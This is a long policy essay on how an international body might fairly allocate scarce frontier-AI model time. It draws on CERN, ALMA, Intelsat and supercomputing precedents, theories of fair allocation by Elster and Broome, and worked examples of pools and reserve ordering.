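China moved first when 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua, which is Chinese state media, describes the founding agreement only in general terms, saying that WAICO is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and notes that China is building WAICO outside the United Nations system.

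The same article reports one concrete offer, Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. The places are on courses for people and don't include time using a model. Even so, WAICO could become a supplier fairly easily if China wished, because Chinese companies already release strong models that anyone can download. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat was calling for such an organisation in June while the G7 countries discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. Many governments may find an open Chinese model easier to get than a closed American one.

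European governments have concentrated on oversight. In September more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for compulsory testing of frontier models. They also proposed exploring an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach dangerous capabilities. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, objects to the institution and would prefer many connected bodies with separate jobs, as on the internet. This idea suits allocation quite well, because regional bodies could each buy capacity and run their own allocation rounds, and a supplier that cut off one would not cut off the others.

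Other plans also do little to secure a supply of model time. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts, calls for fairer access to computing power and recommends a platform under the UN General Assembly. The platform would handle coordination, deliberation, standard-setting and oversight, none of which would supply model time. In May, OpenAI backed a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), but the body's purpose would be safety, standards and oversight. In November, a joint declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada described advanced AI that is "widely available to all" as a shared interest, but endorsing that phrase does not commit a government to fund anything.

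### Why states agreed to share CERN, ALMA and Intelsat

European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because after the Second World War none of them could afford accelerators to match those that American physicists were building. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, brought governments together, and twelve of them signed the CERN convention in 1953. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council, so Germany pays far more than Greece and has the same formal say. Committees of scientists choose the experiments, and no country has a quota of time on the machines.

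Rich members accepted this partly because they could not afford the facilities alone, and partly because little was at stake for their security. The convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so a state whose physicists lose a competition can still read the winners' findings. An AI body can't copy that arrangement, because a company that gets time on a frontier model has no duty to publish what it does with it, and rivals without the same access would lose out. Politics eventually affected access to CERN too. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse, and in late 2024 several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost their places.

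ALMA, an array of 66 radio antennas in Chile, grew out of separate American, European and Japanese plans for smaller instruments. The US National Science Foundation and the European Southern Observatory agreed to build it together in 2003, and Japan joined soon afterwards. Each partner supplied antennas and other equipment as well as money. A board of the partners oversees a joint observatory in Chile, which runs the array. Because shares of observing time depend on contributions, a funding agency could tell its parliament what the country would get before anyone had written a proposal. This feature is probably the easiest to justify to a finance ministry, but it doesn't help countries that can't contribute.

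Intelsat, the first global satellite communications organisation, is the closest match for AI in that a single country had the technology. The United States wanted to lead a worldwide network, and in 1964 it signed an interim agreement with a small group of mostly Western states. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and began with 61 per cent of the investment and the votes. The interim terms let new members dilute that share, but never below about half.

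Other governments, especially the French, disliked American control. They accepted it because they got a working system quickly and because the agreement committed everyone to negotiate permanent terms. Those terms, agreed in 1971 and in effect from 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the system and capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent. The United States had given up its majority within a decade. Forethought's draft treaty copies the commitment to negotiate permanent terms, calling for final arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A US government that had built AGI would have much less reason to renegotiate than Comsat did.

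Intelsat charged uniform rates for circuits and launched more satellites as traffic grew, so it didn't need a committee to rank its users. An AI body could do the same only while supply kept up with demand. If demand were ten times supply, charging everyone the same rate would still leave nine in ten applicants without time.

### Whether the leading state would share

The United States has most of the chips and the strongest models. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington imposed the June ban for domestic reasons and didn't consider the effect on its allies because they were too weak. A government with that attitude has no obvious reason to give part of its supply to an international committee.

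Forethought replies that the United States would gain other countries' money and researchers, priority access to the most advanced chips, and the support of American engineers who might refuse to work on a purely national project. The other founders could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines for printing the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to take part, and so loses the chipmaker TSMC.

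The problem with this reply is timing. Forethought admits that many of the threats look unlikely today and would become credible mainly if governments believed that AGI was close and would bring an explosive acceleration. The plan therefore depends on a belief that Forethought thinks American leaders probably will not hold.

Intelsat is weaker support for the reply than it looks. A telephone network is worth more to its owner when more countries connect to it, and a satellite over the Atlantic needed ground stations on both sides, so the United States could not have had a global network alone. An American AI company, by contrast, gets the full use of its own model whether or not anyone in Kenya has access. The nearest equivalent to the benefit of connecting more countries is revenue, which gives developers a reason to sell abroad but gives the government much less reason to share control.

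The objection is strong against joint ownership but much weaker against buying capacity, because the United States would only have to refrain from blocking an ordinary sale, and American developers would lobby for that. A body that bought capacity might also have softened the June ban. According to Brookings, Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. A body that had already checked each user's identity and purpose could have offered officials a narrower remedy, though it is unclear whether they would have accepted it.

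### Rivals and slow diplomacy

States that fear each other have shared dangerous technology under conditions before. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In exchange, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. The paper also warns that international agreements are hard to enforce when tensions are high, which is when an AI body would need them most.

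Access that the body can monitor and withdraw is somewhat easier to share than a copy of the model. That helps with a laboratory in a rival country, but not much with the rival's government, which is unlikely to send its security work through servers that an adversary can read. The US government would not want American chips to serve that government either. Forethought tries to build trust through hardware, with data centres spread across the founding states, switches that let every founder shut them down, and, if engineers can make that work, model files that only two-thirds of the founders together could decrypt. These measures protect the founders from one another but give little reassurance to China, which could join only as a lesser member.

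A single world body therefore looks unlikely. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. WAICO and a Western purchasing body could divide the field similarly, and a country like Indonesia might apply to both. That would not be so bad for ordinary claimants, since two suppliers are safer than one, but it would weaken screening, because an applicant that one body had refused as dangerous could try the other.

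Setting up an AI body by treaty could also take too long, since treaties take years and models are replaced within months. ALMA's partners signed in 2003 and inaugurated the array in 2013. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, four years after the convention. On either schedule, an AI body would be choosing users for a model the public had long stopped using. Abecassis and colleagues want a small management team that can act quickly under the oversight of member states, and they admit that their precedents would need heavy adaptation to move fast enough.

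Intelsat moved much faster, launching its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, less than eight months after the interim agreement. It could do so because Comsat had already ordered the satellite and the members had put off the hardest constitutional questions. A body that bought its capacity could do the same. A few governments could sign a short agreement, hold a first round within a year and settle permanent voting rules afterwards. The danger is that temporary terms tend to favour whoever wrote them, and the first winners will defend them.

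The purchase contract can deal with part of the problem. Under a contract for a particular model, the body's blocks lose value each time the developer releases a better one. A contract for the developer's newest model avoids this, but each new model may cost more to run, so the same money buys fewer blocks. The drug-discovery team that won 80 blocks in January might get only 50 on the new model in April. The body could let winners choose between the old model and the new one, as long as the developer kept the old one running.

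## Choosing the grounds on which a claim counts

An international body with model time to give out must decide what makes one claim better than another. Elster, in *Local Justice*, studied how institutions decide this for organ transplants, college places, layoffs and military service. Roth (1993), reviewing the book, describes a distinction from it that fits AI well. In selection, an institution ranks people and serves them from the top until the good runs out. In admission, it compares each person with a threshold and accepts everyone who passes. Capacity scarcity calls for selection, while deliberate scarcity calls for admission, in which a claimant's poverty or talent is irrelevant.

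An institution allocating scarce access can rank people by how much good they would do with it, how badly off they are or how much they have contributed. It can also give everyone the same amount, sell to the highest bidder or draw lots.

### Ninety blocks and three claimants

Suppose the body has 90 blocks left and three claimants, each of which could use all of them. Reviewers scored the claimants for merit out of 10, giving 9 to a leading university laboratory, 7 to a health agency in a poor country and 5 to a state. The agency has no other access to the model. The blocks cost 90 units, of which the laboratory paid 30, the state 60 and the agency nothing.

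| Rule | Laboratory | Health agency | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score first | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Greatest need first | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| In proportion to contribution | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| In proportion to merit | about 39 | 30 | about 21 |

The last row divides the blocks in proportion to the three scores, which add up to 21, so the laboratory gets 9/21, the agency 7/21 and the state 5/21. Each claimant does best under at least one of the rules, so each could argue sincerely for a different one.

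In the table, any number of blocks counts as useful. That is true of some work. An agency that uses the model to answer nurses' questions can answer a third as many with 30 blocks as with 90. But an AI agent that runs out of blocks halfway through a long task may produce nothing usable. If each project needs at least 45 blocks, an equal split wastes the entire supply. So does dividing by merit, because the largest share is 39. Dividing by contribution wastes the laboratory's 30. The body would do better to give 45 blocks each to two claimants and none to the third.

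### Benefit

A block of access costs the same to provide whoever uses it, which is a reason to give it to whoever will do the most good with it. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) compared eight rules for rationing things like organs and vaccines. They accept that doctors should save five lives rather than one if nothing else distinguishes the cases, but they object that a total leaves out how the benefit is distributed. Treating a few people for appendicitis and capping a great many people's teeth can add the same number of healthy years, but each appendicitis patient gains far more. Likewise, a body that allocated AI access by total benefit could prefer a tool that saves ten million office workers a minute a day to one that diagnoses a rare fatal disease.

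How benefit is measured also depends on who measures it. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee decided which kidney patients would get scarce dialysis. One of its criteria was social worth, and it favoured parents and churchgoers. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, treats the case as a warning to anyone training an algorithm to copy people's judgements about who deserves help.

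Das also distinguishes two rules. An institution can choose the people who will be best off afterwards, as some selective schools do by admitting the most gifted children, or the people who will gain most, as battlefield doctors do. Suppose the laboratory could do work worth 6 points with models it already pays for. The body's blocks would then raise the laboratory's score from 6 to 9 and the agency's from 0 to 7. Choosing by final score favours the laboratory, and choosing by gain favours the agency.

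A telescope committee can mostly ignore this difference, because a team that needs the Webb telescope usually has no substitute. A body that allocates access to a commercial model can't, since many applicants could buy some access elsewhere. Its reviewers would have to ask what each team would do if it were refused, and applicants would have a reason to make their alternatives look worse than they are.

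### Need

Helping the worst-off first has wide appeal. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports an experiment in which people asked to imagine a shortage agreed most with treating the most serious cases first. Yet Persad and colleagues reject this rule outright. A surgeon who gives a liver to the sickest patient may pass over someone healthier whose disease is progressing, and who could be worse off when their own liver fails. Treating the sickest first makes sense only if another liver will be available in time for the healthier patient.

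This objection is weaker for model time than for donor livers. If capacity grows quickly, a laboratory that loses to the health agency this spring may well get time in the autumn, although by then a newer model may be available and a rival may have published first.

Another objection to both is that the people who are worst off may be too badly off to benefit much, an observation by Elster quoted in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz 2007). A clinic without reliable electricity has a greater need than the health agency but could do less with 90 blocks.

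Ranking by need also rewards people for appearing needy. Persad and colleagues report that some American transplant centres misrepresented their patients' condition to get organs for them. The health agency's strongest argument for priority is that it has no other access, so it might turn down a cheap subscription to keep its place at the front of the queue.

### Equal shares

When people cannot agree on whose claim is better, equality may be the only rule they will all accept. *Paradoxes of Equality* (Theopolis Institute, 2017) quotes Elster's example of the right to vote. The rich, the educated, the old and the well-born each had an argument for counting more, and only one vote per person could win stable agreement. States that distrust one another might settle on equal shares of model time for the same reason.

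Votes still work when millions of people have one each. But in the invented round, a project that needs 80 blocks would get 8 under equal shares, which may be of no use to it. The body would also have to decide who or what gets an equal share. Equal shares for states would give Tuvalu as much as India, and with equal shares for applicants, a university could get more by splitting one proposal into forty.

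### Contribution

There are both backward-looking and forward-looking reasons to reward contributors. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) gives the example of Anna, who worked one day a week on a joint project, and Beta, who worked three. The project ends up worth 20, and it seems fair for Anna to get 5 and Beta 15. By the same reasoning, the laboratory gets 30 blocks and the state 60.

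Pies and Viebranz describe Elster's argument that many rewards for past contributions are really incentives, because an institution announces in advance what it will reward. Roth notes that Singapore presumes people are willing to donate their organs and gives those who object only secondary access to transplants. If the state pays for two-thirds of the blocks and receives none, it may stop paying, and the next round would have 30 blocks instead of 90.

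The health agency is the obvious counterexample, as it contributed nothing because it had nothing to contribute. Persad and colleagues would reward past contributions only from people who have made serious sacrifices and are irreplaceable, such as living organ donors. A rich state's payment is not much of a sacrifice, though the state may be hard to replace.

Contributors' claims also depend on whether they bought blocks or backed a project. Wintein and Heilmann distinguish a debt, which is owed in full regardless of other people's claims, from a share, whose size depends on those claims. If the body sold the state 60 blocks and the laboratory 30, it owes 90 in total. If a supplier then cut the delivery to 45, a proportional division would give the state 30 and the laboratory 15, and both could fairly complain that the body still owed them the rest. If the two had only paid into a common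 fund, the body could give some of the blocks to the agency without breaking a promise.

### Price

Persad and colleagues dismiss rationing life-saving treatment by ability to pay. Lives do not usually depend on access to an AI model, and developers already sell most of that access, so the case for a market deserves more attention here.

If the body auctioned the 8,000 blocks in the invented round, each claimant would state how many it wanted and the most it would pay for each. The body would fill the highest bids first until the blocks ran out, and charge every winner the highest losing bid for each block. This could take days, while the Webb telescope's review takes months. Bids would also provide information that reviewers lack, because a team with a cheap alternative would not offer much. Applicants now have reason to exaggerate their needs, and they would ask for less if they had to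 pay for each block.

An auction could also raise a lot of money. If blocks that cost the body $10,000 each sold for $25,000, it would have $120 million left after paying for the round. That could buy 12,000 more blocks for people who cannot pay, if a developer had them to sell.

One problem with auctions is that a bid depends on the bidder's wealth as well as on how useful the blocks would be. At $25,000 a block, an 80-block project would cost $2 million. An advertising firm could pay that to improve its campaigns slightly, while the health agency could not afford it even to save lives. Bids also leave out the effects on everyone else. Most of the benefit from better diagnoses would go to patients rather than to the agency's budget, and a firm might bid only to keep blocks away from a competitor. A body that only held auctions would also add little, because the developer could hold them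 itself and keep the profit.

The body could keep the auction but remove the advantage of wealth by giving claimants a currency they could spend only on blocks. Feeding America, a network of food banks, has distributed donated food this way since 2005, giving more of the currency to food banks that serve more poor people. Bids in such a currency still show who wants the good most, but they don't raise money. Someone also has to decide how much of it each claimant gets, which brings back the argument about need and merit.

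### Chance

A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, and it requires almost no information about the people in it. It also prevents a tiny difference between two candidates from deciding the outcome. But Persad and colleagues point out that drawing lots is a poor way to choose between a patient who would gain 40 years of life and one who would gain four months.

Elster argues in *Taming Chance* (1987) that drawing lots makes sense when there is no good reason to prefer one person to another, or when people's claims are too different to compare. Institutions rarely admit this: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." In the invented round, reviewers would have to choose 50 of 900 good applications, and their reasons for the last few choices could easily be rituals of this kind.

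The American Thoracic Society, a doctors' organisation, has defended first-come, first-served access to intensive care as a "natural lottery". Persad and colleagues reject first-come, first-served allocation because people who are wealthy, well informed or well connected reach the front sooner. People also change their behaviour to move up the queue. Roth cites a 1993 report that American doctors had begun putting unborn babies on the waiting list for hearts so that they would gain priority by the time they were born. A waiting list for a new AI model would favour firms that can assign someone to watch for the announcement.

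### Broome on claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) proposes a single account of fairness that explains both proportional shares and lotteries. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out how it works. For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. A fair allocator satisfies claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims get equal treatment and a weaker claim gets something. Fairness in this sense depends only on how people are treated relative to one another. If three people have equal claims and none of them gets anything, the allocator has been perfectly fair. It may still have done wrong, because claims also ought to be satisfied and the good would go to waste.

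Broome considers a lottery second best. When two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, a lottery gives them equal chances but unequal results, so it is fairer than simply handing the good to one of them but less fair than withholding it from both. An allocator should hold the lottery only if the benefit of using the good outweighs the unfairness of the result. Piller notes that two rival states might prefer that neither of them get a prestigious project. Two hostile states competing for the last places on a powerful hacking model might have the same preference, and the allocator might then do best to leave those places empty.

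When claims differ in strength, Broome recommends a weighted lottery. If all 90 blocks had to go to one claimant and merit measured the strength of claims, the laboratory would have a 43 per cent chance of winning, the agency 33 per cent and the state 24 per cent. Elster describes a weighted lottery for land in Georgia in 1832, which gave ordinary citizens one chance and favoured groups, such as orphans and veterans of the Revolutionary War, two.

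The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's theory with the case of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. Hooker saw no unfairness in giving it to the person who would otherwise die, and thought it wrong to take even a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing that life for a finger. Piller agrees about such extreme cases but argues that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in them, because it would be too unfair if the person with the much weaker claim won. When claims are nearly equal, Piller agrees with Broome that a slightly less needy candidate should still have some chance.

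A greater good can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that if you can save either five people or one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five anyway.

Under Broome's definition, the state has a claim if the body promised it blocks in return for money, and the agency has one if the body's charter promises access to those who have none. But it is not clear that anyone owes the laboratory blocks for being good at science. The benefits of its work would mostly go to other people, so they are a reason to give it blocks but may not give it a claim. Dividing the blocks 39/30/21 therefore looks like Broome's rule but uses a merit score as if it measured what is owed. The body could change this by publishing a call that promised to judge applications on merit. Applicants would then have a claim to an honest ranking, though not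 to any particular number of blocks.

### Mixing the grounds

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single rule covers everything that matters, and Elster found that institutions almost always combine several. Persad and colleagues also distinguish rules that omit something relevant from rules that include something irrelevant. An institution that ranks people by merit can correct for ignoring need by adding it as a criterion, but if wealth helps decide who gets a heart, adding other criteria doesn't remove its influence.

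Institutions often combine grounds by giving points for each, as the American system for allocating organs does. The result then depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the body gave equal weight to need, contribution and merit, and averaged the last three rows of the table. The laboratory would get about 23 blocks, the agency 40 and the state 27. If contribution counted double, the state would overtake the agency, with about 35 blocks to its 30. Arguments about fairness don't settle what the weights should be, so whoever sets them decides who gets the most blocks. And if each project needs 45 blocks, both formulas waste the whole supply, because no applicant gets that many.

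Using each ground for a different decision may be easier. The charter could define who is eligible, reviewers could rank eligible projects by the benefit that access would add, and a lottery could decide near-ties. The body could limit contributors' rights and paid access to separate parts of the supply, and reserve another part for need.

### The principle that facilities follow

*Physics Today* found that facilities mostly allocate access by scientific impact. Even at ALMA, where each partner's contribution determines its share of observing time, reviewers choose among proposals by scientific merit.

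Scientific impact is a reasonable basis because the applicants are scientists who judge one another's work by similar standards and publish what they find. Claimants outside science have little reason to accept it. The health agency wants better care for its patients, and a panel of scientists might call its project routine because nobody would learn anything new from it. A water company looking for flaws in its software will produce no papers, and a company with a new drug may want to keep its results secret. Even the state's low score could mean only that the reviewers were judging the wrong thing.

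A merit rule can also exclude people through the evidence it requires. Pies and Viebranz recount how Yale in the 1920s sought students from all over the country. This looked neutral, but its purpose was to reduce the number from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. A body allocating AI access that asked for a list of past publications would probably have no such purpose, but it would still turn away most ministries and clinics.

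### A Dutch attempt to write an access policy

The closest worked attempt to turn principles like these into an access policy is a paper from the Netherlands, *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026). It starts from Broome's rule and adds that both law and ethics determine who has a claim and how strong it is. The paper applies its six-step method to a small quantum computer, with 16 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), which SURF, the Dutch IT cooperative for research and education, was due to host in 2026.

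1. The host lists the laws and contracts that already govern access. SURF's machine belongs to a European public-private partnership, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which controls half its capacity. The partnership can sell up to 20 per cent of its half to commercial users, who skip peer review.
2. The host works out what it is free to decide. SURF and its partners control the other half, though the authors advise them not to admit outsiders more freely than the partnership does.
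3. The host states its values. SURF already had a list, consisting of autonomy, justice and humanity.
4. The host looks for conflicts between them. Allocating by scientific merit alone respects researchers' autonomy, for example, but favours those with the most knowledge and resources, which sits badly with equal opportunity.
5. The host puts these conflicts to the people affected, who advise but do not decide. SURF held a workshop in February 2025.
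6. The host turns the workshop's solutions into recommendations and takes any unresolved conflicts back to the third step.

Workshop participants proposed resolving the conflict between merit and opportunity by prioritising each in turn. SURF would first train new users and learn what the machine could do, and later favour the best science. Participants also suggested giving the newest equipment to leading researchers and opening older versions to the public.

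Neither idea transfers easily to AI. SURF expected to expand its computer after two years, enough time for beginners to become experts, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. An old quantum computer can serve the public without taking anything from the new one, but an old AI model runs on chips that could be running the latest model. Offering the older model would free capacity only if it needed less computing power or ran on chips that could not run the new one well.

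Many participants wanted SURF to sell time only as long as the income left after covering the cost of serving paying customers improved the machine or helped users with less money. Others wanted to charge as much as scarcity allowed. The first view is a good starting point for an AI body because it gives a reason to sell some time and a reason to stop. The European cap is only a tenth of the whole machine, and the Dutch work does not show that this is the right amount.

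The method helps a host find its conflicts but does not produce a ranking. With the three claimants, the body would first read its contract with the state. If it had promised the state 60 blocks, only 30 would remain, too few for either the laboratory or the agency if each project needed 45. The values in the third step would come too late to matter. An AI body would need to settle its principles before signing contracts with its funders, but Lane and colleagues assume that the host has already bought the machine.

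The advice also depends on who attends. SURF's participants came from its own staff, Dutch and Belgian research institutions, a Dutch government inspectorate and a centre that studies quantum technology and society. Their suggestions for admitting foreign users included calls on topics that mattered to the region and preference for applicants who would share their results with it. These conditions make sense for a Dutch cooperative, but a health agency in Kenya might have proposed different ones. Lane and colleagues leave open what recourse people should have if an access policy overlooks them.

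## Dividing the supply before ranking anyone

Merit, need and contribution favour different claimants when everyone competes for the same time. Facilities avoid much of that conflict by splitting their time into pools before reviewing proposals. A country that paid for a tenth of a telescope then knows roughly how much time its astronomers will get, and a student who wants three hours doesn't have to compete with a survey that wants a hundred.

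### Member shares at ALMA

ALMA, the array of radio antennas in Chile, offered 4,300 hours on its main antennas for the year that began in October 2026. Europe and North America each have a 33.75 per cent share, East Asia has 22.5 per cent and Chile, as host, has 10 per cent. Reviewers rank the proposals on their science, and staff then build an observing queue from the ranked list while keeping each region close to its share. ALMA tells applicants that it can therefore decline a proposal and accept a lower-ranked one.

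The regions don't request time in proportion to their shares, so the standard for acceptance differs between them. The requests below are for 2026, from the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026), and the acceptances are for 2025, from its *ALMA Cycle 12 Proposal Review* (2025).

| Region | Share of time | Hours requested per hour offered (2026) | Proposals accepted in the top two grades (2025) |
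|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 10% | 5.2 | 21 of 141 (15%) |
| East Asia | 22.5% | 8.1 | 52 of 360 (14%) |
| Europe | 33.75% | 10.2 | 70 of 587 (12%) |
| North America | 33.75% | 7.7 | 66 of 487 (14%) |

If ALMA had divided the 2026 hours in proportion to requests, Chile would have had about 256 hours instead of 430, and Europe 1,693 instead of 1,451. A single ranked list might have left Chile with even less, because its proposals tend to rank below average.

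ALMA does not balance time between regions on its smaller array of 7-metre antennas. In 2025 European teams requested 5,236 hours on it and North American teams 5,460, but only 511 European hours received one of the top two grades, compared with 1,094 North American hours. Much of this time goes to projects that also won a place on the main antennas, so the gap is weak evidence of which region had the better science. But it shows that regions with almost equal demand can receive very different amounts of time when there are no fixed regional shares.

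ALMA applies its shares loosely. Under the users' policies that ALMA (2026) issued in March, staff balance the regions over two years rather than one, and count only observations that produced usable data. Within a region, a country's share may not be binding at all. Canada has a nominal 7.125 per cent of the North American share. According to CASCA's *ALMA Matters*, a newsletter item from the Canadian astronomers' society, Canadian teams won 1.8 per cent of that share in one year and 13.9 per cent in the next. Their average over all years is 6.9 per cent, close to Canada's nominal share.

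Each ordinary ALMA proposal counts against the share of its principal investigator's region, which gives a team from several regions a reason to choose its leader by region. ALMA's policies require researchers to register where they spend most of their time, and forbid a team to submit the same proposal under two regions. Chile has additional eligibility rules. An AI body that reserved places by country would need similar rules, or American laboratories would soon start naming colleagues in Nairobi as lead applicants to get places reserved for Kenya.

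Scientists from outside the partnership can apply too. The regions give up time for them in proportion to their shares until outsiders reach 5 per cent of the total, and North America covers anything beyond that. The partners have set no minimum share for outsiders, who in 2025 won time for 2 of their 65 proposals and received about 1 per cent of the hours.

### Small, large and urgent requests

Facilities also divide applicants by the size of the request, mainly to save reviewers' effort. ALMA sends requests for less than 50 hours on the main antennas to distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another. Larger programmes go to an expert committee. In 2025 that committee had 18 members and a chair, and 79 outside assessors helped it judge 43 proposals. ALMA scheduled six on its recommendations. The other 1,600 proposals were too many to review this way.

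The large programmes have priority in the queue, but ALMA limits how much of it they can fill. In 2026, applicants requested 5,352 hours for them, more than the main antennas had available for the whole year.

The Netherlands makes a similar split for its national supercomputer, Snellius. According to Lane and colleagues, the Dutch research council evaluates large requests, while small ones go directly to the operator, SURF.

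Some requests can't wait for the next call. ALMA's director can give up to 5 per cent of the year's time, about 215 hours, to short-lived events and to urgent science that nobody could have proposed earlier. ALMA's *DDT proposals*, the rules for this time, bars resubmitting a rejected proposal without substantial new information, which keeps applicants from using the urgent route simply to appeal a rejection. A standing committee advises the director, normally within two weeks, but the director can approve a request within 24 hours if it can't wait. The committee also represents ALMA's partners. The Joint ALMA Observatory's *ALMA Director’s Discretionary Time Proposals* (2025) lists two members each from East Asia, Europe and North America, one from Chile and one from the observatory.

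Since October 2026, teams that apply for urgent time have had to accept that their data become public as soon as they receive them, unless the director grants an exception of up to six months. A health agency tracing an outbreak with a frontier model could accept a similar rule. A water company could not publish the flaws the model had found until it had repaired them, so a body allocating AI access would have to set the delay by the type of work.

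### How public computing programmes divide their time

Supercomputing centres use the same pools but give the small ones a larger role. ACCESS, the US National Science Foundation's programme for sharing university supercomputers, has four tiers. Projects exchange credits for time on particular machines.

- Explore projects get up to 400,000 credits for a short description of the work.
- Discover projects get up to 1.5 million for a one-page proposal.
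- Accelerate projects get up to 3 million, and a panel reviews a proposal of about three pages.
- Maximize projects have no fixed ceiling, but their teams write up to ten pages and can apply only twice a year.

Researchers can apply for the lower three tiers at any time. A team can use a small project to find out what it needs before asking for more, which gives reviewers some evidence for judging the large requests.

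The US Department of Energy divides the time on its largest machines, among them Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, into three parts. Its INCITE programme awards up to 60 per cent to about 80 projects a year. Researchers from any country can apply, but they have to show that their software can use a machine of that size. The department keeps another part for its own priorities, and the laboratories' directors give out the rest, often to newcomers who are still preparing their software for a full INCITE proposal.

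The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership that helps buy European supercomputers, divides time on them first by who paid. It controls half the time on the largest machines and 35 per cent on mid-sized ones, matching the EU's part of the purchase price. The host country and its partners control the rest. For LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, the countries in the host consortium divide their half according to what each paid. EuroHPC then divides the EU's share by purpose. In 2025 it added a route for firms developing AI, with quick decisions on requests for up to 5,000 hours on a graphics chip, a somewhat fuller check up to 50,000 hours, and full evaluation above that.

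The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American pilot that began in 2024, is the closest precedent for allocating access to a powerful AI system, because some of its donors offered access to models as well as chips. It has short start-up projects, longer research projects and a separate route for teaching. Some donors also reserved their contributions for particular uses or groups before reviewers saw any applications. At the launch, OpenAI pledged up to a million dollars of model credits for research on AI safety and the social effects of AI, and up to 250,000 dollars for historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minorities. Anthropic offered access for ten climate researchers.

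ACCESS and EuroHPC's route for AI firms both give small requests a light review and reserve the fullest review for large ones. That practice should transfer to model access with little change. The European method of dividing computing time according to financial contributions is harder to transfer, because a body allocating AI access would also want to serve countries that paid nothing.

### The invented round in three pools

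Suppose the body divides its 8,000 blocks before the half-year round opens. It sets aside 6,000 blocks for 75 main awards of 80 blocks, 1,200 for 240 small awards of 5 blocks, and 800 for urgent needs.

The 1,000 main applicants now compete for 75 places instead of 100, so oversubscription in the main pool rises from 10:1 to 13.3:1. The small pool replaces 15 main awards and the urgent pool replaces ten, but 240 clinics, students and small firms can find out whether the model is useful to them. This seems worthwhile, provided the body limits each institution to one or two small awards. Otherwise, a team could assemble its 80 blocks from sixteen small requests without panel review.

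The urgent pool is 10 per cent of the supply, twice ALMA's ceiling. We have no record from which to calculate the right size. People wait less time when rounds run every six months than they do at ALMA, which is a reason for a smaller pool. But a utility that learns of a serious software flaw can't wait even six weeks.

### Why the order of filling matters

Suppose the body reserves 15 of the 75 main awards for applicants from states without a frontier developer. Reviewers have ranked all 1,000 applications in one list. Ten applicants from these states are in the top 75, eight of them in the top 60. The number of awards the group receives depends on a detail that the public call might easily leave out.

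If the body fills the reserved places first, the 15 best applicants from the group take them. Ten of the 15 would have won anyway. The 60 open places then go to the best remaining applicants, all of them from states with a frontier developer, because the group's sixteenth applicant ranks below 75th. The group gets 15 awards in total.

If the body fills the open places first, they go to the top 60 on the list, eight of whom are from the group. The reserved places then go to the next 15 from the group, so the group ends up with 23 places.

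| Rule | Awards to the group | Awards to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 10 | 65 |
| Reserved places first | 15 | 60 |
| Open places first | 23 | 52 |

Both orders fit the sentence "15 of 75 places are reserved", yet the reserve adds five awards in one case and thirteen in the other. The general rule is short. Let *q* be the number of awards, *r* the number reserved, and *g(k)* the number of group members among the top *k* on the list. As long as the group has enough acceptable applicants, it receives:

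- reserved places first: the larger of *r* and *g(q)*
- open places first: *g(q − r) + r*

If the body fills reserved places first, the reserve is a minimum. It has no effect if the group would have reached it anyway, so 20 group members in the top 75 would win 20 awards with or without it. The European Space Agency negotiated a minimum of this kind on the Webb telescope, at least 15 per cent of the observing time for European astronomers, who have won more than that on merit. If the body fills open places first, the reserve is added to whatever the group wins in open competition. The body could produce the same 23 awards by reserving 23 places and filling them first.

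The US government issues 85,000 H-1B visas for skilled workers a year by lottery, 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Officials used to draw those 20,000 first and put the losers into the general draw for the other 65,000. In 2019 they reversed the order and estimated that up to 16 per cent more people with advanced degrees would win, about 5,300 a year, even though Congress had not changed either number.

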